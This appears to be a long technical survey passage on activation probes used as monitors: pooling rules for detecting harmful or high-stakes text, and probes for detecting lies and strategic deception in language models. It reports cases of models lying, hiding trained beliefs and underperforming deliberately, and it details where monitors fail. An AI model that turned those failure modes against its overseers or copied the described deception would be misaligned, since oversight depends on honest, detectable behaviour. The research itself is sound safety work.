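The maximum suits a redundant property, and the mean suits an additive one. None of the six rules directly detects a combination of words, so detecting a joint property depends on the language model having already combined the parts in some token's activation, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the message about a Tylenol overdose.

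### A probe for high stakes

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on about 8,000 short messages written by GPT-4o in English, French, German and Hindi. The messages came from pairs of situations, such as a class that discovers a factory polluting the sea and a class that is losing interest in its compost bin. Early versions relied too heavily on telltale words, so the researchers removed messages containing the most predictive ones.

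The six test sets were quite different from the training data. They included medical reports, conversations between doctors and patients, social media posts about mental health, and chats in which a model uses software tools. Half the texts in each set were high-stakes. The probes used activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 80 layers.

Learned attention reached an average AUC of 0.916 on the test sets, compared with more than 0.99 on new artificial messages. Softmax scored slightly higher than attention on the test sets, and the mean was close behind both. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means did nearly as well on the doctor-patient conversations, perhaps because a few words are enough to determine the stakes there. The last token did poorly throughout.

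McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the best three rules did well because they take every token into account. This is only a partial explanation, because the activation at the last token can also contain information from the whole text. Another possible reason is that medical reports end very differently from the short messages in the training data. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026), a later study of unsafe answers, is consistent with this second reason. It trained and tested probes on prompts paired with answers, and its last-token probe had an AUC of 0.972, just below 0.982 for the mean.

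The main advantage of a probe is that it takes little compute. An attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate monitoring model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, a million times as many. This comparison leaves out the computation of the activations, since the chatbot has to compute them anyway to write its answer.

The probe was less accurate than the best monitoring models. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of low-stakes texts, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes texts, while the best monitoring model detected 55%. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using a probe as a first filter. In one test, they ran a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter monitor only on the 40% of texts where the probe was least certain, and combined the two scores. This worked as well as running the monitor on every text.

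Single words could still mislead the attention probe. It classified a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and changed its classification when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

### Windows for text that is still being written

A monitor that can stop a chatbot in the middle of an answer has to score the text before it is complete. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built such a probe to detect harmful exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. During training, they average the scores of the latest 16 tokens:

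$$\bar s_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} s_{t-k}$$

Without averaging, one token with a misleadingly high score could flag the entire exchange. Cunningham and colleagues expect harmful content to produce high scores over many consecutive tokens, so its average score should still be high.

The labels create another difficulty, because they apply to whole exchanges and do not show where the harm begins. Suppose two exchanges start with the same harmless paragraph, and only one later becomes harmful. A probe trained to predict the label at every token would be pushed toward a probability of 0.5 during that paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful. The researchers avoid this by giving each position a weight in the training loss:

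$$\text{Loss} = \sum_t w_t\,\text{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar s_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar s_t}}{\sum_u e^{\bar s_u}}$$

Here $y$ is the label, $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is the usual penalty for a wrong probability. Positions with low scores have little weight, so the probe can give the opening paragraph a low score with almost no penalty. A high score in a harmless exchange has a large weight and a large penalty.

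The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain harmful information. Averaging and weighting each improved detection, and combining them worked best. The probe did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

In use, the probe replaces the window with a running average, which requires storing only one number:

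$$r_t = \gamma s_t + (1-\gamma)\, r_{t-1}$$

The constant $\gamma$ plays a similar role to the length of a window. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the running average for text A peaks at 0.5, and the average for text B climbs to almost 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the average for text A peaks at 2.5, so a single word can again dominate.

### Very long inputs

Kramár and colleagues examined what happens when a probe trained on short prompts is used on very long ones. Their long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of it computer code. They propose a *rolling attention* rule, which takes an attention-weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and then the maximum over all windows. The table gives error rates for this rule and several others:

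| Pooling rule | False alarms, short lookalikes | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Maximum of running average, $\gamma=0.5$ | 16.8% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Attention | 10.1% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Maximum | 4.7% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
| Rolling attention | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
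| Attention, trained on long prompts | 7.0% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison because they apply different pooling rules to the same trained linear probe. Changing the rule nearly eliminated missed attacks in long prompts but raised false alarms on long harmless prompts from 0.5% to 13.6%. The probes in the other rows pass each activation through a small neural network before pooling, which may account for some of their advantage over mean pooling.

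The mean fails on long prompts because the many irrelevant tokens dilute the few relevant ones. If 100 tokens score 5 and the other 899,900 score 0, the mean is about 0.0006. Attention can have the same problem. For 100 relevant tokens to receive half the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, each needs 9 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a text of 900,000 tokens, each needs about 9,000 times the weight. A probe can fit short prompts without learning such a large difference. Training on long prompts solved the problem but took 22 times as much compute.

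The maximum has the opposite weakness, since every additional token is another chance for a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a 1,000-token text would raise a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token text about 59% of the time. Averaging over short windows reduces isolated high scores without diluting a short harmful passage across the whole text.

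The error rates also depend on the threshold. Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold using short prompts, and counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The mean might still be higher for long attacks than for long harmless prompts, even though nearly all of those attacks fall below a threshold that suits short text.

### Evidence over a segment

He and colleagues argue that the probe of Cunningham and colleagues still relies too much on isolated technical terms, because its training loss gives most weight to the highest-scoring windows. They average the $K = 8$ windows with the highest scores instead:

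$$s_{\text{text}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{top }K} \bar s_t$$

They also add a penalty for uneven scores:

$$\text{Penalty} = \frac{\sum_t p_t\,(\bar s_t - \mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}, \qquad p_t = \sigma(\bar s_t/2)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the window scores, weighted by $p_t$. The penalty is large if a few windows score far above the rest. The researchers apply it only to harmless exchanges, because a harmful one may contain evidence in several separate places. Applying it to all exchanges made detection slightly worse.

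The formula is meant to require several windows to support an alarm, but it does not strictly enforce this. Each window starts one token after the previous one, so neighbouring windows overlap almost entirely. In text A, the single high token raises 16 windows to 0.31. The top eight all contain that token, so their average equals the best single window's score of 0.31. The rule does reduce the score of a somewhat longer burst of high tokens, and the penalty acts against isolated peaks.

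In the tests on biological weapons with Llama-3.1-8B, the new method reached an AUC of 98.2%, compared with 97.4% for the earlier sliding-window probe. With false alarms held at 1% of harmless exchanges, it detected 36% more harmful exchanges than earlier probes that work on unfinished text.

Two more specific tests address the reliance on technical terms. The first uses conversations about biology, only some of which violate a safety policy. The researchers measured performance with a *log-space AUC*, which covers only false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives more weight to the lower rates. Random guessing would score about 2%. The new probe scored 68%, compared with 54% for softmax pooling and 20% for rolling attention. When the harmless examples were ordinary chats, the new probe scored 96% and rolling attention 93%. Harmful conversations about biology are evidently much harder to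 distinguish from harmless ones about biology than from everyday chat.

The second test has 448 innocent requests that mention dangerous organisms or toxins, for example in crossword clues, translations or a search for names of fictional diseases. The new method's AUC was higher than the sliding-window probe's by 1.5 points with Llama and 2.7 points with Qwen3-8B. These gains are larger than those on the main biological tests, as expected if the new method relies less on single terms. But another probe did even better with both models. All the probes performed worse than on the main tests, as did a fine-tuned classifier that reads the text.

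Some false alarms remain. Most of the probes flagged a user who wanted advice on a strategy game about spreading a plague. Long expert discussions can also cause false alarms, because many technical terms in a row can produce the sustained high scores that the method counts as evidence of harm.

### The best rule depends on the text

He and colleagues also ran their method on the six high-stakes test sets from McKenzie and colleagues. The table compares average log-space AUCs for Llama-3.1-8B on those sets and on seven tests about chemical weapons:

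| Pooling rule | High stakes | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 67.1% | 55.7% |
| Softmax | 67.7% | 67.0% |
| Attention | 69.7% | 75.1% |
| Rolling attention | 62.8% | 70.2% |
| Sliding window | 65.9% | 78.9% |
| Top eight windows with penalty | 66.5% | 81.7% |

The three rules that use the whole text at once were best for high stakes, and the ranking was the same with Qwen3-8B. For chemical weapons, the two methods that train on sliding-window averages were best and the mean was worst. He and colleagues point to length as one reason for the difference. The weapons exchanges average about 3,000 tokens and the high-stakes texts about 300, so averaging dilutes a short incriminating passage more in the weapons exchanges. They also note that the definition of high stakes is looser.

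One weakness of the chemical tests is that a probe could partly distinguish harmful examples from harmless ones by their format. The harmful examples come from people trying to obtain dangerous information, while many of the harmless ones are exam questions. Reading the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers instead of the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds, raised the chemical score by 12 points, compared with 2.7 points for replacing the sliding-window pooling method with the new one.

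Whether the monitor has to work during the answer also affects the choice. Guan and colleagues tested four rules on answers from Qwen2.5-32B, first on complete answers and then while the model was writing:

| Pooling rule | AUC, complete answer | Unsafe answers detected during writing | Safe answers with a false alarm during writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.982 | 90.8% | 8.1% |
| Last token | 0.972 | 61.8% | 14.5% |
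| Rolling mean | 0.971 | 91.3% | 1.7% |
| Attention | 0.965 | 82.4% | 4.7% |

The mean worked best on complete answers. While answers were still being written, the rolling mean detected about as many unsafe ones as the mean, with far fewer false alarms, and typically detected them after 14% of the answer rather than 29%. A mean over only a few tokens is unstable, which may explain some of the false alarms near the start of an answer.

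The best pooling rule can differ even between related properties. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) tested how well probes detect environmental, social and governance topics, three areas that investors use to assess companies. The last token worked best for environmental content, and the maximum worked best for the other two. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the pooling rule and the type of probe together.

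### Conflicting evidence on learned attention

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether a language model's forecast of a real event would prove correct. They argue for pooling in general, because a single activation holds information from earlier tokens only in a compressed and filtered form, and pooling over the text recovers information that no single position retains. The weak last-token results of McKenzie and colleagues fit this argument.

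Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found that learned attention was consistently worse than a plain mean at detecting unsafe answers. The mean also uses every token, so this result is compatible with the case for pooling. However, it conflicts with the results of McKenzie and colleagues and of He and colleagues, where attention did at least as well as the mean.

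The amount of training data may explain part of the conflict. Bakker and Louizos had 600 training examples per dataset, and only a minority were unsafe. If a tenth were unsafe, the probe would have had about 60 unsafe examples to learn which tokens matter. McKenzie and colleagues had about 8,000 messages and found that the mean did best with small training sets. When Bakker and Louizos gave the rare unsafe examples more weight in training, attention improved substantially but still generally did worse than the mean.

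Answer length may also matter. In one of the two datasets, attention did almost as well as the mean on short answers but much worse than the mean on long ones. A long answer has more tokens for the probe to weight, and with few unsafe examples the probe can easily learn to favour tokens that correlate with the label by chance.

The disadvantage of attention depends on how the activations are represented, as well as on the rare examples and long answers. Bakker and Louizos wanted probes that work on more than one language model, so they replaced each activation with a list of its angles to the activations for 600 reference prompts. When they trained probes on the ordinary activations instead, attention and the mean performed about equally well, although the labels were just as unbalanced. Repeating the comparison for both kinds of input with more unsafe examples would show how much the representation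 and the data each contribute.

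## Honesty and deception in a model's answers

A lie detector for a language model checks whether the model's own answers are honest, whereas probes for harmful intent concern the user's purpose. Asking the model whether it is being honest is not enough, because a model that hides something may also lie about hiding it.

Three properties of a statement are easy to confuse: whether it is true, whether the speaker believes it, and whether the speaker means to mislead. Suppose someone says, "This car has never been in a crash." The speaker could be any of these people:

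| Speaker | True? | Believed? | Meant to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dealer who knows the car has a clean history | Yes | Yes | No |
| A dealer who has not heard about a crash | No | Yes | No |
| A dealer who is hiding a crash | No | No | Yes |
| A dealer who tries to hide a crash that never happened | Yes | No | Yes |
| An actor playing a dishonest dealer | No | No | No |

The sentence has the same words in all five cases, so a detector that uses only the sentence has to give all five the same score. Its AUC for each property is therefore 0.5.

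Researchers differ in which of these properties they study. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false, which covers both the dealer who is hiding a real crash and the actor. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on *strategic deception*, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something, so the actor is excluded. Both definitions refer to beliefs, which researchers usually infer from what a model answers when nothing in the prompt encourages a false answer.

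The AI Liar dataset contains 27 similar examples for language models, each with an honest and a deceptive version. The user's question and the model's answer are identical in both versions. Only the *system prompt*, the instructions that a chatbot receives before the conversation, determines whether the answer is honest or deceptive. A probe can still distinguish the versions because the activations at the answer's tokens also contain information from the system prompt.

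### Early probes for truth

Research on lie detectors began with probes for truth. The main early studies, from 2022 and 2023, used models that are now several generations old, so they matter mostly for their methods and the objections they provoked.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier to predict whether a statement is true from a model's activations as it reads or generates the statement. They tested the classifier on topics that were not in its training data. Their labels record only whether a statement is true, so despite the title, the classifier learned to detect false statements, whether they are lies or honest mistakes.

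A probe trained on human labels also depends on what the labellers know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, developed a method without labels, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS):

1. Turn each question into two statements, $x^+$ with the answer "yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "no".
2. Record the activation at the end of each statement. Subtract the average of all "yes" activations from the "yes" group and the average of all "no" activations from the "no" group, so that these two words no longer separate the groups.
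3. Train a linear probe $p$, which gives the probability that a statement is true, to minimize this loss, averaged over the questions:

$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The squared difference is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The minimum penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. The loss does not determine which side is "true", so for each test set Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

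The researchers tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The researchers also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations therefore still contained correct answers that the model no longer gave. Most of the other models were not misled this way, so this evidence comes largely from one model.

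A CCS probe can track a feature other than truth, because other features also take opposite values for the two statements. Suppose every question also mentions Alice's opinion. A probe that outputs 1 for the statement Alice agrees with and 0 for the other has a loss of zero, whether or not Alice is right. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out more generally that, once CCS has removed the difference between "yes" and "no", the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge.

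### Truth directions and their effects

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) returned to labelled data but used very simple statements. Most followed templates for locating cities ("The city of [city] is in [country]"), translating Spanish words or comparing numbers. The models were Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

To find the relevant activations, the researchers patched activations between two prompts, one ending with the statement that Toronto is in Canada and the other with the statement that Chicago is in Canada. The model had to label the statement as true or false. Patching at the city's name and at the end of the prompt affected the label, as expected, but so did patching at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. Like the commas in film reviews, the full stop seems to hold a summary of the sentence.

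In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy. True statements are usually more probable, so these probes might have detected how probable a text is instead of whether it is true. To check this, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes on nonfactual text that ended with a likely or an unlikely token. Those probes did worse than chance on some datasets in which true statements are less probable, so the probability of the text does not explain the transfer.

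They also tested whether the directions affect the model's labels. They added a direction to the activations of false statements and measured the *normalized indirect effect*:

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

Here $PD$ is the average difference between the model's probabilities for "TRUE" and "FALSE". $PD^+$ is its value for true statements, $PD^-$ for false ones, and $PD^-_*$ for false ones with the direction added. An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. The table gives results for the Spanish translations:

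| Training data for the direction | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference of means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Number comparisons, "larger" and "smaller" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The last row casts doubt on the claim that these are truth directions. The direction from likely and unlikely text was derived from data without any facts, yet when computed by difference of means, it had a larger effect than the direction from number comparisons in both models. When computed by logistic regression, its effect was smaller. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish translations, so changing either could produce the same labels. Repeating the intervention on negated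 translations, where the correlation is −0.89, would separate the two.

### The objection about negation

Levinstein and Herrmann objected in 2023 that Azaria and Mitchell's probes fail on statements that contain the word "not". A probe for truth should also work on negated statements, so the failure suggests these probes had learned something that merely correlates with truth in their training data.

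Marks and Tegmark suggest that this could be a close association between two words. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated in "Paris is in France", which is true, and equally in "Paris is not in France", which is false. A simple model shows what follows. Let $\theta_T$ be the direction for truth and $\theta_A$ the direction for association, and suppose each feature adds or subtracts its direction. The differences of means for plain and for negated statements are then

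$$v_{\text{plain}} = 2(\theta_T + \theta_A), \qquad v_{\text{negated}} = 2(\theta_T - \theta_A)$$

and their dot product is

$$v_{\text{plain}} \cdot v_{\text{negated}} = 4\big(\lVert\theta_T\rVert^2 - \lVert\theta_A\rVert^2\big)$$

If association is the stronger feature, the directions for plain and negated statements are opposite, and a probe trained on plain statements labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true. If the features are equally strong, the directions are perpendicular. If truth is stronger, they start to align. In the 13-billion-parameter model, Marks and Tegmark found that the directions for plain and negated city statements were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and aligned in later ones.

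In this model, the two differences add up to $4\theta_T$, so training on plain and negated statements together cancels the association. Adding negated city statements to the training data did improve accuracy, mainly on negated translations.

Bürger and colleagues (2024) proposed another solution. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) describes it as using two directions, one for truth and one for *polarity*, meaning whether a sentence is affirmative or negated.

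Both replies address negation but not a broader form of the objection. Marks and Tegmark's statements are all simple and uncontroversial, so a probe for whether a statement is commonly believed or easy to verify would do just as well on them as one for truth.

### From truth to honesty

*Inference-time intervention*, introduced by Li and colleagues in 2023, aims to make a model's answers more truthful. It trains a linear probe on the output of each attention head, selects the heads with the most accurate probes, and shifts their outputs in a direction associated with truth while the model writes. Li and colleagues found that the difference of means gave a better direction than logistic regression or CCS. The method substantially improved results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Because those results measure only whether answers are true, they do not show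 whether the model had previously given answers that it internally represented as false.

In *representation engineering*, Zou and colleagues placed the same true scientific statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be untruthful, and recorded the activations at each token of the statement. They used principal component analysis to find the main direction among the differences between the two conditions. The truth of the statements cannot produce these differences, because both versions contain the same words. The differences could still come from the instruction itself, since a model may represent "I have been told to lie" separately from an intention to lie.

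Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research turned this design into a supervised deception detector in 2025. In their *instructed pairs*, a system prompt describes the assistant as honest or deceptive, the user asks for a fact, and the assistant begins a true statement, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The statement stops a few words early, so it could still end truthfully or falsely. The researchers trained a logistic regression probe on activations from layer 22 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers, using only the tokens of the unfinished statement. The probe scores a new answer by averaging over the answer's tokens.

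They tested it on concealed insider trading, on deliberate underperformance in safety tests, and on a dataset called Roleplaying. Its 371 scenarios give a character a reason to lie, and each has an honest and a deceptive answer to the same question. On Roleplaying the probe had an AUC of 0.964. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* gives results for similar probes on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, also trained on instructed pairs:

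| Dataset | Same in both versions | Different | Best AUC, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed pairs | Request and true statement | Instruction to be honest or deceptive | 1.00 |
| AI Liar | Question and answer | Information about the situation | 0.99 |
| Roleplaying | Scenario and question | Answer | 0.71 |

The system prompt separates the two classes in the training data and in AI Liar, but not in Roleplaying. A probe that only recognized prompts that call for deception would therefore do well on the instructed pairs and AI Liar, but no better than chance on Roleplaying. A perfect probe for truth would be at chance on the instructed pairs, because both versions contain the same true words. The 70-billion-parameter model's much better result on Roleplaying may come from its size, as the study of the smaller model suggests. That study also found that steering along its deception directions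 hardly changed how deceptive the smaller model's replies were.

### Detection at a fixed rate of false alarms

A monitor needs a suitable threshold as well as a good ranking. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set their threshold to flag 1% of ordinary answers and reported catching at least 96% of deceptive ones. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they could reproduce this performance only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The probe averages its scores over each answer, but the code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary answers. With a threshold based on the averages, detection on Roleplaying fell from 96% to 73.2%.

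The direction of this change is surprising because averages usually vary less than single-token scores, which should lower the threshold and raise detection. Short answers might explain it. Suppose 98 ordinary answers have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two have 5 tokens each, all scoring 3. A threshold just above 0 then flags about 0.1% of tokens but 2% of answers. To flag at most 1% of answers, the threshold has to rise above 3, which makes the probe miss more lies.

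### Which answers count as deceptive

Smith and colleagues argue that deception detectors are hard to test mainly because there are too few answers that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception.

A model may give a false answer as a reflex, without planning to deceive. A stick insect misleads predators this way, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may simply be responding to the name. Smith and colleagues illustrate how to check for this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. Researchers can similarly vary the information about the listener in a language model's prompt and see whether the answer changes.

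A model may also give a false answer because it is writing fiction. In one test from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the US president whether classified documents are safe after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that they were safe, but wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and voice. MASK would label this reply dishonest, but the model may have been writing for a reader who knows that the scene is invented. When the researchers asked the model who would be most likely to write such prompts, it very often guessed "AI safety researcher".

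A model instructed to lie may not be lying, because a prompt can change what the model represents as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in the system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen, whereas after MASK prompts, asking the model to stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity. They conclude that the system prompt may have changed Gemini's belief, which would make its claim an honest mistake.

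In another case, a user says that the correct answer to a multiple-choice question will help them build a biological weapon and asks for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. An attempt to deceive the user would probably not include this explanation. Smith and colleagues suggest that the wrong letter was an attempt to refuse while still following the instruction to reply with a letter.

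An answer that seems deceptive may come from a reflex, a role or a plan to deceive. These may have little in common inside the model, so a probe that works on one could miss the others. Smith and colleagues also discuss targeting statements the model knows are false, a broader category than strategic deception and presumably easier to elicit. They expect similar difficulties, because a false statement can also be a reflex or part of a role, and researchers would still have to establish what the model believes when it answers.

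### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar and colleagues introduced Liars' Bench in 2025, which contains several kinds of lies that open models generated. Moustafa and colleagues tested probes on four parts of it, using Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They trained the probes on other examples of honest and deceptive answers, with activations taken at a fifth and two thirds of the model's depth. For comparison, they trained a probe for each part on half of that part's examples, after adding a question asking the model whether its last response was deceptive.

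| Part | Subject of the lie | AUC, one fifth | AUC, two thirds | AUC, trained on the same part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | The model itself, such as whether it is human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender Secret | Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm Pressure, choice | The answer to a question on a dangerous subject | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Harm Pressure, report | Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

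An AUC of 0.14 is well below chance, but reversing the probe's sign would raise it to 0.86, so the probe does detect a difference between the two groups. In this part, the lies are denials of dangerous knowledge and the honest answers are admissions of it. The probe may respond to misbehaviour in general and score admissions as worse than denials. The high scores in the last column are also ambiguous, because a probe could reach them just by separating denials from admissions.

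The two-direction method of Bürger and colleagues averaged an AUC of 0.48 in these tests, compared with 0.47 for ordinary logistic regression, so correcting for negation did not help with these lies.

Errors in the labels limit what any detector can achieve. If a share $\varepsilon_1$ of the answers labelled as lies are honest and a share $\varepsilon_2$ of those labelled honest are lies, a detector that always recognizes a lie and gives all lies one score and all honest answers another has

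$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2}{2}$$

Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check the labels on Llama-3.3-70B's answers in the multiple-choice part of Harm Pressure. The checking model disagreed with 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of those for honest answers. If every disagreement were a labeling error, a perfect detector would have an AUC of only about 0.77. The true limit is probably higher, because many disagreements come from mistakes in the answer key, and a model that contradicts its own earlier answer may be lying even if the key is wrong.

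### Lies with a checked belief

Cooney and colleagues tried to build better tests by training models to hide a belief and then looking for evidence of it. They made 13 such models from the 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6, which can write out their reasoning before they answer. One assumes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine "allée" and explains why in its reasoning. When asked directly whether it thinks the user is male or female, it denies having any information, although it mentions in its reasoning that it knows.

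The researchers discarded any response whose reasoning did not clearly show the belief. They then tested the gender models on new tasks where the belief would be useful but not essential. Qwen 3.5 acted on the trained gender in 60% of cases, and Qwen 3.6 in 78%. An earlier model from another group, trained to assume a woman, still assumed a man 23% of the time. If a model doesn't hold the belief, its denial is not a lie, and a detector should not flag it.

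For comparison, they also collected lies that the prompt requested or encouraged, on trivia questions the model otherwise answered correctly. The table shows the median results for three detectors on the Qwen models. *Balanced accuracy* averages the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it passes.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
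|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instructed pairs | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The "did you lie?" probe uses the activation where the model answers that question after its original reply. The last detector uses the model's yes-or-no probabilities for 50 questions unrelated to the conversation.

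The instructed-pairs probe still ranked lies above honest answers 75% of the time, but its balanced accuracy was close to 0.5, the same as guessing. Its threshold was set on ordinary conversations and evidently didn't suit the new ones. For example, a detector that flagged 5% of lies and 1% of honest answers would have a balanced accuracy of 0.52.

To find the reason for the drop, the researchers ran the gender test on models that had the secret in their system prompt and no special training. The instructed-pairs probe was still near chance, so it fails on this kind of lie whether the model is trained or prompted to tell it. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, which suggests that the models' special training caused its drop.

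A language model that read the reasoning and the answers was best at detecting the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues that methods based on a model's internal activations are more promising than monitoring its text. The result does not refute this, because Cooney and colleagues had selected lies that are visible in the reasoning. They acknowledge that this approach is circular. To show that a model believes what it denies, researchers need a setting where the belief becomes visible. Finding one is already a form of lie detection, so the test cannot include lies that leave no trace anywhere.

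Across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to identify prompted lies more accurately in more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. The researchers did not test whether this holds for trained lies.

### Detectors that learn the setting

A fine-tuned model can use more of its activations than a probe on one layer, so it might learn a more general idea of lying. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. They elicited lies in 12 settings by asking a question neutrally, asking it again under pressure and comparing the answers. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies used in training, but it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on other kinds.

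The detectors transferred between settings that looked alike. Training on denials of the ability to draw with text characters helped detect models that deliberately played chess badly, since both involve a claim of inability, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. When asked, the much larger Qwen3-235B recognized lies with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning.

Labels were a problem here as well, and about a quarter changed when a stronger model reviewed them. In one setting, for instance, the model sees examples in which a star marks the correct answer. It then chooses a wrong answer that has a star and justifies it without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues label this a lie about its reasoning, but they also point out that the part of the computation that writes the justification may have no access to the reason for the choice. In that case the model is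 mistaken about itself, and there is no dishonesty to detect.

In a later study, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) directly tested which shortcuts lie detectors use. They had three models answer questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant consistently says, even if the character would believe it, because it misinforms the reader in the same way.

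If each answer follows its own system prompt, the prompt alone reveals the label. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the character's prompt. They added three tests in which a particular shortcut points to the wrong answer:

- *Likelihood.* The prompt contains examples that reward wrong answers, which makes another wrong answer more probable.
- *A character's belief.* The system prompt describes someone who privately believes, for instance, that 7 × 6 = 13.
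- *Compliance.* The prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The two answers are "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, and "[11]", which is wrong but in the right format.

The table gives AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B, where values below 0.5 mean that a probe tends to rate false answers as more truthful than true ones:

| Training data of the probe | Own prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
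|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed pairs | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Representation engineering | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

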